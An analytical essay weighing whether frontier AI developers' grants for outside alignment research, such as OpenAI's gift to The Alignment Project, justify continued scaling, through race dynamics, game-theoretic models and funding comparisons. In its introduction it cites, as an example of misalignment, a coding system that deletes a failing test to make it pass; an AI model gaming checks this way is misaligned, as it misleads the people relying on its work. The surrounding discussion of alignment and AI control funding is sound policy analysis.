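# Can Funding External Alignment Research Justify Continued Frontier AI Development?

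## What developers pay outside researchers to do, and what they say about it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers and users intend, even when the system is highly capable. The companies that build the most capable systems do a lot of this work themselves, and several also pay universities, nonprofits and independent researchers to do it. Some people think a company that funds enough safety research has partly earned the right to build more powerful systems. Others think the research may be excellent and still not settle whether the company should build them. Developers seldom state the first view explicitly, so it matters what they pay for, on what terms, and what they have claimed.

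A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. These companies reached that level largely by *scaling*, which means using more computing power, data and training to raise capability. *Capability restraint* means slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. *External alignment research* is alignment research by people who do not work for a frontier developer, whoever pays for it, so the term covers both a Stanford physicist on a grant from OpenAI and a nonprofit that takes no company money.

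A small example of misalignment is a coding system that deletes a failing test when a programmer asks it to make the test pass. An attentive programmer will catch that, but misalignment is more worrying in systems that people can no longer check so easily. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods which work on today's models may not hold up on later ones. Alignment is also narrower than "AI safety" as companies use the phrase, which includes spending on biological threats, protecting children and testing models for dangerous knowledge. These may be good causes, but a pledge to "safety" or "resilience" is not necessarily a pledge to alignment, and the difference matters a great deal when estimating how much money goes to alignment.

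### OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project

The best-documented case is OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project, a government-run British fund that pays for alignment research anywhere in the world. Business Today reported in *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* that OpenAI promised the money, about £5.6 million, on 19 February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created and runs the fund. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's contribution.

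The institute had launched the fund in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller backers joined in February 2026, when a further £12 million brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. The UK government's press release from the same week, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, doesn't give the amounts Microsoft, Amazon or Anthropic contributed, so OpenAI is the only developer whose contribution can be calculated.

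The fund covers two problems, which the UK AI Security Institute set out on its page *Our priority research areas*. The first is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when the systems may attempt them. Researchers often call this work "AI control". The second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions, and researchers often reserve the term "alignment" for this work.

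The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a two-stage process. Applicants first submit a short expression of interest, which the institute scores on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team and its budget. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor", and a panel that excludes the sponsors judges the proposals. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. If the full £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would cover about a dozen grants of that size. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once a project has reported on its milestones, and it can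 add computing credits and advice from its own researchers.

Three projects highlighted by the institute show the range of work these grants support. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board, is building what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to AI systems. As part of the project, they are studying what changes when a designer can make an agent forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour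 follows a known probability distribution. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary algorithm will settle on, and they hope that a more predictable method will also let people steer training towards safer ones.

None of this looks much like product work for OpenAI, which took care to present itself as a hands-off donor. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money neither created a new selection process nor influenced the existing one, and simply allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The fund's rules are a little looser. Each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and funders other than the institute may attach different terms to their grants. Still, the timetable favours OpenAI's account. The rules date from before OpenAI joined, and the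 institute had planned to decide on first-round applications in November 2025, three months before OpenAI's announcement. There is no evidence that OpenAI scored applications by its own criteria, though it might have had a use for that option in a second round.

That second round has not opened. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and the government both said it would open in the summer, and the institute still expected this in March. By August the institute had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Some of the people who had run the fund were by then setting up a new nonprofit, Resolution, but neither they nor the institute has linked the two events, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. OpenAI's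 $7.5 million has so far paid for part of one cohort of researchers.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI began its case for the grant by arguing that no single organisation can ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) is safe and beneficial. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at the company, made the same point in the government's press release and added that the field needs independent teams who test different assumptions.

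By itself, that would justify almost any donation to almost anyone. OpenAI also makes a more specific argument about who should do which work. Some alignment research requires access to the newest models and a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI regards companies like itself as the natural place for it. For many other inquiries, it wrote, "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". In economics, a lab can lack a comparative advantage even in work it does better than others. If OpenAI's researchers could do theoretical work slightly better than a university group, they might still do better to leave it to that group, because each month on theory is a month away from experiments that only they can run. The university group gives up much less by doing the theory. A project on the economics of incentives or on computational complexity can start without an unreleased model, so it makes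 sense to pay an outsider for it.

OpenAI's remaining reason is to hedge, since progress may depend on breakthroughs that reshape the problem, and today's dominant methods may not scale. It therefore wants outside work that is "uncorrelated" with its own. For example, if ten projects each have a 20% chance of success but all rest on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 20%. If they are fully independent, that chance rises to about 89%, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Real projects fall between these extremes, and success is seldom all-or-nothing. The reasoning still holds, though, and it gives a company a reason to fund people who think its own approach is mistaken.

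OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knows which approaches will last as capabilities advance. That uncertainty could be a reason to spend more on research, to build more slowly, or to do both, but OpenAI cited it only as a reason to spend more on research.

OpenAI did not go on to claim in its announcement that the grant entitles it to keep scaling. It described outside research as running in parallel with its own, and Glaese said that the funding "complements our internal alignment work". OpenAI did not offer to make its training plans depend on what the grantees find, or promise them a fixed share of its budget. It treated continued progress in capabilities as a given that research has to keep up with. Where OpenAI did defend its way of developing AI, it relied on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems while strengthening the safeguards,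 so that problems surface early and the company learns what works. That defence does not depend on the $7.5 million grant.

British ministers came closer to linking the research to the spread of AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that "we can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it", and the government expected progress on alignment to support adoption in hospitals and public services. These statements concern the use of AI and the benefits of research that succeeds in making it trustworthy. They don't claim that funding research makes the next, larger training run acceptable, and the sources cited here don't show OpenAI making that claim either.

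### Other routes for developers' money

A pooled fund such as The Alignment Project puts a third party between the developer and the researcher, but developers have also funded researchers more directly. In December 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme for outside alignment and related safety research on AI systems much more capable than people, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The programme has ended, but grants from that period appear in the accounts of OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Observer found that the nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research and $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded. Those two grants made up about a quarter of the year's giving.

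Fellowships fund people instead of projects. The Fast Grants included one for graduate students, and Anthropic runs a programme that gives fellows a stipend and computing resources for several months of safety research. The total cost of these programmes is unknown. They also only partly fit the definition of external research. Fellows are not employees, but Anthropic's researchers mentor those in its programme, who are probably less free to choose their problems than a professor with a grant.

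Credits are cheaper still for the giver. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training and adjusting models. According to *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), applicants can study how alignment fails, but also how to make openly released models harder to misuse and how to forecast risk. The split among these topics is unknown. A $50,000 credit costs the company only what it spends to run the machines, which may be much less than $50,000, but it can be nearly as good as cash for a researcher whose main expense is computing. It is debatable whether Thinking Machines counts as a frontier developer, so the example is better evidence about this form of aid than about the largest companies.

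The largest commitments come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", with no time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, as WTOP reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At the end of 2025 its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so its capacity to give rises and falls with OpenAI's value. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing, which the New York Times had obtained.

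Only part of this money is for alignment. AI resilience is one of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programmes, and it covers biosecurity and other aims as well as "AI model safety". Model safety in turn includes independent testing and industry standards as well as foundational research. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Foundation launches $130M AI resilience push* put the 2026 resilience grants at over $130 million across biology, cybersecurity, model safety and the protection of young people, again without a breakdown. The source is weak, but if the figure is right, it sets a ceiling on what the announced resilience grants can have contributed to alignment, and the true amount is probably well below it.

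The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025. Observer counted $40.5 million in grants that year to 208 community nonprofits, so if both figures cover the same period, about half a million dollars remained for everything else, including alignment. In October 2026 the foundation announced another $50 million for 163 organisations in community services, the arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). A young foundation's first grants may be a poor guide to its later ones, and this one may be about to change course. In September 2026 it announced that Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, had joined its board. For now, though, outside alignment researchers can infer almost nothing from the headline figure of $25 billion about how much money is available to them.

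Anthropic has not said how much of its new Public Benefit Fund, if any, will go to alignment research. On 18 October 2026 the company said it would commit 5% of its shares to the fund, a limited liability company that Anthropic will own. The board may add a further 2% of shares for each 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline (Reuters in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*). At a valuation of $965 billion (Zawya, *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*), 5% is worth about $48 billion on paper. Anthropic has suggested large donations to nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people. The example it gave was the effect of AI on jobs, for which it had already set aside $200 million (The New Indian Express, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*). If 1% of the fund's paper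 value went to alignment, that would be about $480 million, more than ten times the size of The Alignment Project, but the fund could spend nothing on alignment and still serve the purpose Anthropic has described.

### A comparison from outside the industry

Philanthropists can fund the same research, and in 2026 one made a larger grant than any known to come from a developer. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does not build AI, though its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base, and the other $52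 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. A small part of the base is for grants to other groups. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

Resolution grew out of Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks, and the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which had run The Alignment Project. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the institute, leads Resolution. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* put the number close to 30 by early August. The Alignment Project spread about $36 million (at OpenAI's exchange rate) over 60 teams, while Coefficient has committed more than four times as much to Resolution. The base grant alone is three times the whole fund and fourteen times OpenAI's contribution to it.

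Resolution's founders agree with OpenAI that some alignment work is best done inside the companies, near the models, and that outsiders should take up ideas the companies neglect. But they are blunter about the neglect. They think most safety research at the AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that joining a company would pull them the same way. They also want to be able to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles, which is easier from outside. OpenAI mildly describes outside research as a hedge, while Resolution sees it as a response to a field that is not on track to be ready when much more capable AI arrives. Both can be sincere, but the fact that a developer and a critic fund or do similar research does not show which of them is right about how fast to build.

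### The sums beside developers' revenue and building

OpenAI's revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion the year before, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. Investor.bg quoted her in *Приходите на OpenAI са надхвърлили 20 млрд. долара през 2025 г*, a Bulgarian report that relays Reuters. The $7.5 million grant equals 0.0375% of $20 billion, which OpenAI took in about every three and a quarter hours at its average rate for 2025. The table also compares the other programmes with OpenAI's revenue to give a common sense of size, but this does not imply that OpenAI paid for them.

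| Programme | Date | Sum | As a share of $20 billion | Amount for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grant to The Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | 0.04% | All, including control |
| The Alignment Project, all funders | July 2025 to February 2026 | £27 million (about $36 million) | 0.18% | All, including control |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million | 0.05% | All, with related safety work |
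| Anthropic's fellowships | Since 2024 | Total unknown | – | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines' credits | August 2026 | Up to $50,000 per grant | – | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation, one-year pledge | March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 5% | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation, open-ended pledge | October 2025 | $25 billion | No deadline, so no annual rate | Unknown |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | October 2026 | About $48 billion in shares | Shares, not annual spending | Unknown |
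| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | July 2026 | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | 0.8% | All |

As the last two columns show, every sum that is clearly for alignment is a small fraction of one per cent of the yardstick, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the large sums will reach alignment.

Capital spending, the money that goes into data centres and chips, is a better measure of scaling than revenue, but OpenAI's own accounts would be a poor guide to it. Friar describes a company that keeps a "light" balance sheet by contracting with partners instead of owning its computing capacity, so much of the construction cost falls on other firms. She reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If a gigawatt costs $10 billion to build and equip, that 1.3-gigawatt increase cost OpenAI and its partners $13 billion,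 and OpenAI's grant equals 0.06% of it. The $10 billion figure is deliberately low, since industry estimates that include the chips run to several times that. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the increase cost $52 billion and the grant equals a little over 0.01% of it.

There are two reasons to be careful with these ratios. The first is that alignment theory is cheap. A mathematician needs little more than a salary and some computing time, and £450,000 can fund a small group for a couple of years. The field also may not be able to absorb much more money at once, since Resolution's founders name a shortage of experienced researchers as one of the bottlenecks to spending what funders already offer. A low ratio could reflect neglect, but it could also mean that the outside work worth funding costs little.

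The other reason is that outside grants are probably only a small part of what a developer spends on safety. OpenAI says it invests heavily in its own alignment research but gave no figure. Anthropic's latest funding round was to pay for safety and interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model), computing capacity and new products, but Zawya's report does not give the amount for each. Most developers do not publish their internal safety budgets. If OpenAI had spent just 1% of its 2025 revenue on in-house alignment research, that would have been $200 million, nearly 27 times the grant. It may have spent much more, or less.

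## The argument from funding to continued development, premise by premise

When a developer funds good outside research and goes on training larger models, people tend to run three different claims together:

- (a) A developer that continues ought to fund outside research.
- (b) Funding outside research makes continuing less bad.
- (c) Funding outside research makes continuing permissible.

Only (c) would justify continued development, and someone can accept both (a) and (b) while rejecting it. A man who is about to drive home drunk should turn on his headlights, and the drive is less dangerous with them on, but he still shouldn't drive. Philosophers call this duty to use the headlights a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies to someone who is already breaking another duty. The example shows only that the claims are separate, not that frontier development resembles drunk driving.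 Someone who sees nothing wrong with frontier development doesn't need (c).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 4% if the developer stops, 6% if it continues without funding outside research, and 5% if it continues with such funding. The grants cut the risk by one percentage point, so (b) is true. A developer that will continue regardless also has a strong reason to pay for them, which supports (a). But the risk is still one percentage point higher than if the developer had stopped. People usually praise a grant for reducing the risk from 6% to 5%, but whether the developer may continue depends at least partly on how that 5% compares with the 4% risk of stopping.

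OpenAI came close to asserting (a) when it called independent research "essential" in its grant announcement, but it did not go on to claim (c). In its published case for building frontier models, Anthropic relies on its own research and does not appeal to grants for outsiders.

### The five premises

A defender of (c) needs to show how funding external alignment research makes it permissible to continue frontier AI development. The following premises are a reconstruction of that argument, not any company's published position.

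- P1: If this developer stopped, others would go on, so stopping would lower the risk only a little.
- P2: The grants produce methods that would not otherwise exist and that developers use.
- P3: The methods arrive before the systems that need them.
- P4: After side effects, the grants lower the risk by more than continued development adds.
- P5: Whoever lowers the risk on balance may impose the risk that remains.

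If P1 holds, the developer itself adds little to the risk. In the example above, stopping cut the risk from 6% to 4%. If rivals would build much the same systems anyway, stopping might cut it only to 5.8%, and the grants would then need to remove just over 0.2 percentage points. P2 and P3 are needed for the grants to reduce risk, because a method makes nobody safer if no developer uses it or if it arrives after the system that needed it. P4 compares that reduction with the risk the developer adds, after subtracting side effects such as a developer taking bigger risks because it feels safer. P5 is a moral premise, and the argument needs it because even a developer that lowers the total risk still exposes people to risk they never agreed to.

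The example left out a fourth option, which is to stop building and fund the research anyway. If P2 and P3 are true, this would probably be safer than continuing to build while funding grants, since the world would get the methods without the developer's extra models. A defender can reply that a developer that stops building will soon have no money for grants. Much depends on whether this revenue argument is sound.

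### P1 and the race between developers

Several companies in the United States and China train models at or near the frontier. The race argument for P1 is that if one of them stops, its customers and engineers will move to the others, which will build much the same systems a little later. Anthropic used this reasoning in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a post about AI systems that help to design their successors. It wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation it thinks the world needs. Lawfare, which quotes the passage, agreed that one lab would accomplish little by pausing, but thought that a stop by frontier developers might be a responsible course. According to Dawn, Anthropic also warned that a unilateral or badly coordinated slowdown could reduce safety overall if less cautious companies kept going. Axios' *AI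 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would cede the frontier to China.

The delay caused by one developer's exit depends mainly on its lead. If rivals keep to the same pace, a developer that is six months ahead delays the frontier by six months when it stops, and one that trails the leader doesn't delay it. Six months may be more than "a little". Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. On that trend, after a six-month delay the best systems could handle tasks only about a third as long as they could have without it.

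The grants should be judged by the same measure as a delay. Suppose that 1,000 people worldwide work on alignment and that a year of one researcher's time costs £150,000. A six-month delay would then give the field 500 extra researcher-years before the next systems arrived, while OpenAI's £5.6 million buys about 37. Both inputs are guesses, and the extra time may be worth less if safety research goes better with more advanced models to study. Even so, a defender of continued development who considers a six-month delay too small to matter will find it hard to argue that a dozen grants are decisive.

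### The case for a safety-minded developer at the frontier

The race argument alone gives no reason to prefer one developer to another. Anthropic gave one in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it said it exists largely because it thinks someone has to do safety research on frontier models. Large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes after sudden jumps, and the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change with scale. If large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on them can produce convincing evidence of it.

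Anthropic believes that renting access to someone else's model isn't enough, because research on a model's internals and training requires a company to develop its own. Sam Bowman of Anthropic similarly wrote in *The Checklist* that the company's safety work depends in large part on its access to frontier models.

Anthropic also thinks that research needs a company that can quickly build the results into real systems. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left OpenAI because they felt its leaders weren't taking these matters seriously. He described the years since as almost a side-by-side experiment with two approaches. His first example of Anthropic's approach was its early investment in interpretability research.

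Parts of this case are hard to dispute, including the point that testing whether a method works on a very capable model requires having one. But Anthropic attached conditions to its argument. It admitted to a "difficult trade-off", since well-intentioned research can still speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It also allowed that alignment might be easy, hard but achievable, or close to impossible. In the last case, Anthropic saw its job as gathering the evidence and warning others. In a slightly better case, the job might include halting AI progress while research catches up. It added that it should act as if it may be in one of these bad cases until it has enough evidence that it isn't. On those terms, what a developer learns at the frontier could just as easily be a reason to stop development as to continue it.

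Anthropic's case is also in tension with the rest of the argument for (c), because it depends on the developer being special when P1 implies that the developer is replaceable. Both can be true if rivals would match its capabilities but not its conduct, but the defender would then need some evidence about the rivals. Anthropic's case also concerns research inside the company, whereas OpenAI pays outsiders for work that doesn't need its newest models. An economist at Yale can study incentives whether or not OpenAI trains a larger model, as long as somebody pays. The more safety depends on access to frontier models, the less a grant to that economist helps justify building them.

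### Every developer can say the same

If any one of five developers would be enough to create a 5% chance of catastrophe, the risk stays at 5% when only one stops. Each can truthfully claim that its own exit would not reduce the risk, yet this risk would disappear if all five stopped. P1 can therefore be true of each developer but false of the five as a group.

Developers also cannot all be the most careful one. Anthropic's founders judged that an existing developer was not careful enough, so they started another. By June 2026 investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI, according to Dawn. Someone who distrusts Anthropic could start another company for the same reason. Some people inside the labs have warned about the race this creates. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project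 and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as Axios reported.

### Whether this is an arms race at all

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the usual picture in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), partly in answer to Scott Alexander. His essay for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and he thought AI safety already worked like that. In Grace's summary, he worried that a slowdown would hold back the most careful companies first, that coordinating the whole world would be very hard, and that safety advocates would lose their friends in the labs if they pushed for a slowdown.

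Grace compared three simple games. In each, two players choose whether to build, and building costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she called the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so both players lose ten. In the third game, building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. Her rules give these expected payoffs to the first player:

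| First player / second player | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds / builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Builds / holds back | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Holds back / builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Holds back / holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get −1 each, though they would get 0 each if both held back. In the suicide race, holding back is always better. With a 50% chance of doom, each player does best by matching the other's choice.

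More generally, if the chance of doom is *p* and the rival holds back, building yields 9 − 20*p* and holding back yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10. So a player should always build if *p* is below 45%, copy the rival if *p* is between 45% and 90%, and never build if *p* is above 90%. Grace stressed that her payoffs were made up, and different payoffs would change these thresholds a lot. She argued that nobody should assume AI developers are in the first game.

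P1 is also an assumption in all three games, because the danger is the same whether one player builds or both do. If the rival is going to build, holding back protects nobody. But players join in for the prize, since a player who builds may win ten units and avoids losing ten. A developer can hardly justify a risk to the public by citing its own winnings, so it has to argue that everyone will be better off if it wins.

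Grace built a richer model to test that idea. In it, you and a rival each divide your effort between safety and capabilities. More effort on capabilities raises a side's chance of finishing first, and part of each side's safety work also helps the other. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into capabilities and is a little more likely than you are to misuse a victory. If you put everything into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to the rival.

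In the model, the best choice is to put everything into safety, though most people would probably expect it to be racing. Bringing the certain winner halfway to full safety is worth more than keeping an even chance of winning without any safety.

This supports funding outside research, since published work by outsiders probably reaches rivals more easily than a company's private methods do. It also weakens the case for racing while funding that research, because if the research helps whoever wins, it matters less whether the funder wins. Grace raised a related doubt in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), arguing that this race, unlike a conventional arms race, may be won by the AI itself rather than by one of the sides.

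One good reply from critics of the 2022 essay is that its simple games may understate what developers and governments expect to gain from AI, and how much they fear one another. Even with Grace's own payoffs, someone who puts the chance of doom at 5% is well within the range where the game is an arms race. Another good reply is that developers usually decide whether to make the next model slightly better, rather than whether to build a doomsday machine. Each improvement usually goes well, and nobody knows at which step the danger begins, so a halt would need the agreement of even the most optimistic lab. The second reply seems stronger to me because it applies even to people who take the danger seriously.

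Critics also point out that a slowdown may bind only the companies that admit the danger, and that chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, so progress could jump when it ends. Both worries apply especially to a developer that stops alone. But Grace claimed only that it is "very non-obvious" that racing is promising, and she called her own models probably not very good. Her models give a developer reason to doubt the race argument, but they don't prove that stopping would help.

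### Rivals react, and they can agree

P1 also assumes that rivals will move at the same speed whatever the developer does. Anthropic's early conduct suggests that it didn't believe this. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research, and released a Claude model only after the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic also generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in the field. Those choices make sense only if one company can affect how fast others move.

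Withholding a new discovery prevents rivals from copying it, but if a developer stops, rivals can still carry on with the methods they already have. They might hurry to pick up its customers, or its reasons for stopping might persuade their employees and governments to take the danger more seriously. Persuasion seems more likely if the developer can point to a specific danger that outsiders understand. A pause over vague worries could look like a publicity stunt, especially if the company restarted with little to show for it. No leading developer has yet given up frontier work for the sake of safety, so the size of either effect is a guess.

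Coordination would remove the problem of stopping alone, and Grace argued that it is more common than people suppose. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, despite having no explicit agreement. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The strep A ban is a poor argument for restraint, but it shows that a valuable technology can be stopped.

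AI is a harder case than most of these because so much money already depends on it. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to the AI story. Anthropic's requirements for a credible slowdown are correspondingly strict. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped, according to Quartz (2026). People inside the labs now also support building verification tools, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, who had asked the US government to help.

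According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI believes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules. That is a good argument for rules, but until they exist, a lab that continues development also helps decide the pace.

P1 compares stopping alone with carrying on, but there is at least one option in between. A developer can carry on while publicly offering to stop if its rivals verifiably do the same. If the race prevents it from stopping, it loses little by making this offer, so a developer that cites the race should be willing to make it. P1 is fairly convincing for a company that trails the leaders and would leave quietly, but much less so for a leader that could slow down under conditions it has published.

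### The revenue argument

A defender of the argument would have to show that only further scaling can pay for the grants, because otherwise a developer could stop scaling and fund the research anyway. The amounts involved make this hard to show. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 (the $20 billion that Friar cited was the yearly rate it had reached by the end of the year), so its $7.5 million grant came to nearly 0.06% of the year's revenue. About three weeks of that revenue would fund a grant of the same size every year for a century, even without interest. A developer that stopped scaling would probably lose customers as rivals overtook it, but it could set the money aside first.

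At the present rate, further growth would also add little funding for outside alignment research. If a larger model brought in another $10 billion and the developer gave the same share to this research, researchers would receive about $5.8 million, enough for nine or ten projects of the average size in The Alignment Project. To justify building the larger model, those projects would have to lower the risk by more than the model raised it.

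The revenue argument works better for research inside the company, where safety teams need frontier models and the computing power to run experiments on them. These cost far more than a professor's grant, and a company without frontier revenue might struggle to pay for them. But a defender who argues this way is back to Anthropic's case for a safety-minded developer, which doesn't depend on funding outside research.

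Other funders might pay for the same work. A grant's *additionality* is the amount of work that would not have happened without it. The Alignment Project would have existed without OpenAI, which can therefore claim credit for about a dozen projects at most. Some of those might have found money elsewhere. Five months later, Coefficient Giving committed more than twenty times as much to Resolution.

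On the other hand, The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, and they were probably not all bad. Philanthropic money isn't entirely separate from the industry either, since Coefficient's main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. I'd guess that much of OpenAI's grant paid for work that would otherwise have gone unfunded at the time, but that other funders could have replaced it without great difficulty.

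Some newer pledges rise with the developer's own value, which gives anyone who relies on the money a reason to want the developer to keep growing. Under the terms of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, a 50% rise in the company's value above the baseline could take the fund's stake from 5% to 7%. If the baseline were the company's present value, the fund would then be worth 2.1 times as much, because it would own a larger share of a more valuable company. A slowdown that hurt the company's value would shrink the fund. Some people will see this arrangement as a sensible levy, since the money for public benefit grows as the models become more powerful. A fixed sum paid in advance would avoid the incentive to favor growth, though the company would have to pay it before knowing how much the next model would earn.

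## Whether outside research produces methods that developers use

P2 is the claim that the grants produce methods that developers use and that would not otherwise exist. For that to happen, a funder has to pick a good project, and the grantee has to hire people and get access to models and computing power. The work then has to produce a result, the researchers have to publish it in a usable form, and a developer has to build it into a system. If each of these six steps succeeded 80% of the time, only about a quarter of grants would lead to a method that a developer uses (0.8^6 is about 26%). The 80% is invented, but it illustrates how a grant can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to.

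### What can go wrong between the grant and the use

The Alignment Project's tests of feasibility and practical use are sensible, but they favour proposals whose value a panel can see in advance, and OpenAI said it wanted ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans. The funder may never know if one of the 700 or more rejected proposals contained the important idea, whereas it will probably find out if a funded project fails.

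Grantees compete with the companies for staff. Resolution has far more money than a typical grantee and pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, but it won't match the shares that frontier developers give their employees. A university group with £450,000 is much less able to compete.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship shows how limited outside researchers' access can be. In its April announcement, OpenAI (2026) offered fellows a monthly stipend, computing support, a mentor and credits for its API, the paid interface that lets other people's programs send requests to its models. Fellows "will not have internal system access", so they can study how a released model answers, but they cannot look inside it or watch an unreleased one during training. The programme runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, giving fellows less than five months to produce a paper, benchmark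 or dataset.

OpenAI also gives credits to researchers outside the fellowship. The credits cover only publicly available models and expire after a year, and OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter. Its usage policies still apply, which is awkward for researchers who need to make a model misbehave in order to study it. The programme's page includes a passage for safety researchers who have received a warning.

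A developer may not use even a good published result if it slows training, makes the product worse, or solves a problem the developer doesn't think it has. *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (Waters, 2026) notes that fellows usually advise and have no authority over releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how it would use the fellows' findings in product decisions.

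These limits matter least for theory, because other people can check a proof without access to a model. Resolution argues that theorists have more ways to check whether they are right than researchers trying to raise a test score. But a theorem is far from a usable training method, and someone inside a company has to work out how to apply it. The Alignment Project announced its first grantees only in February 2026, so it is too early to say whether anyone will.

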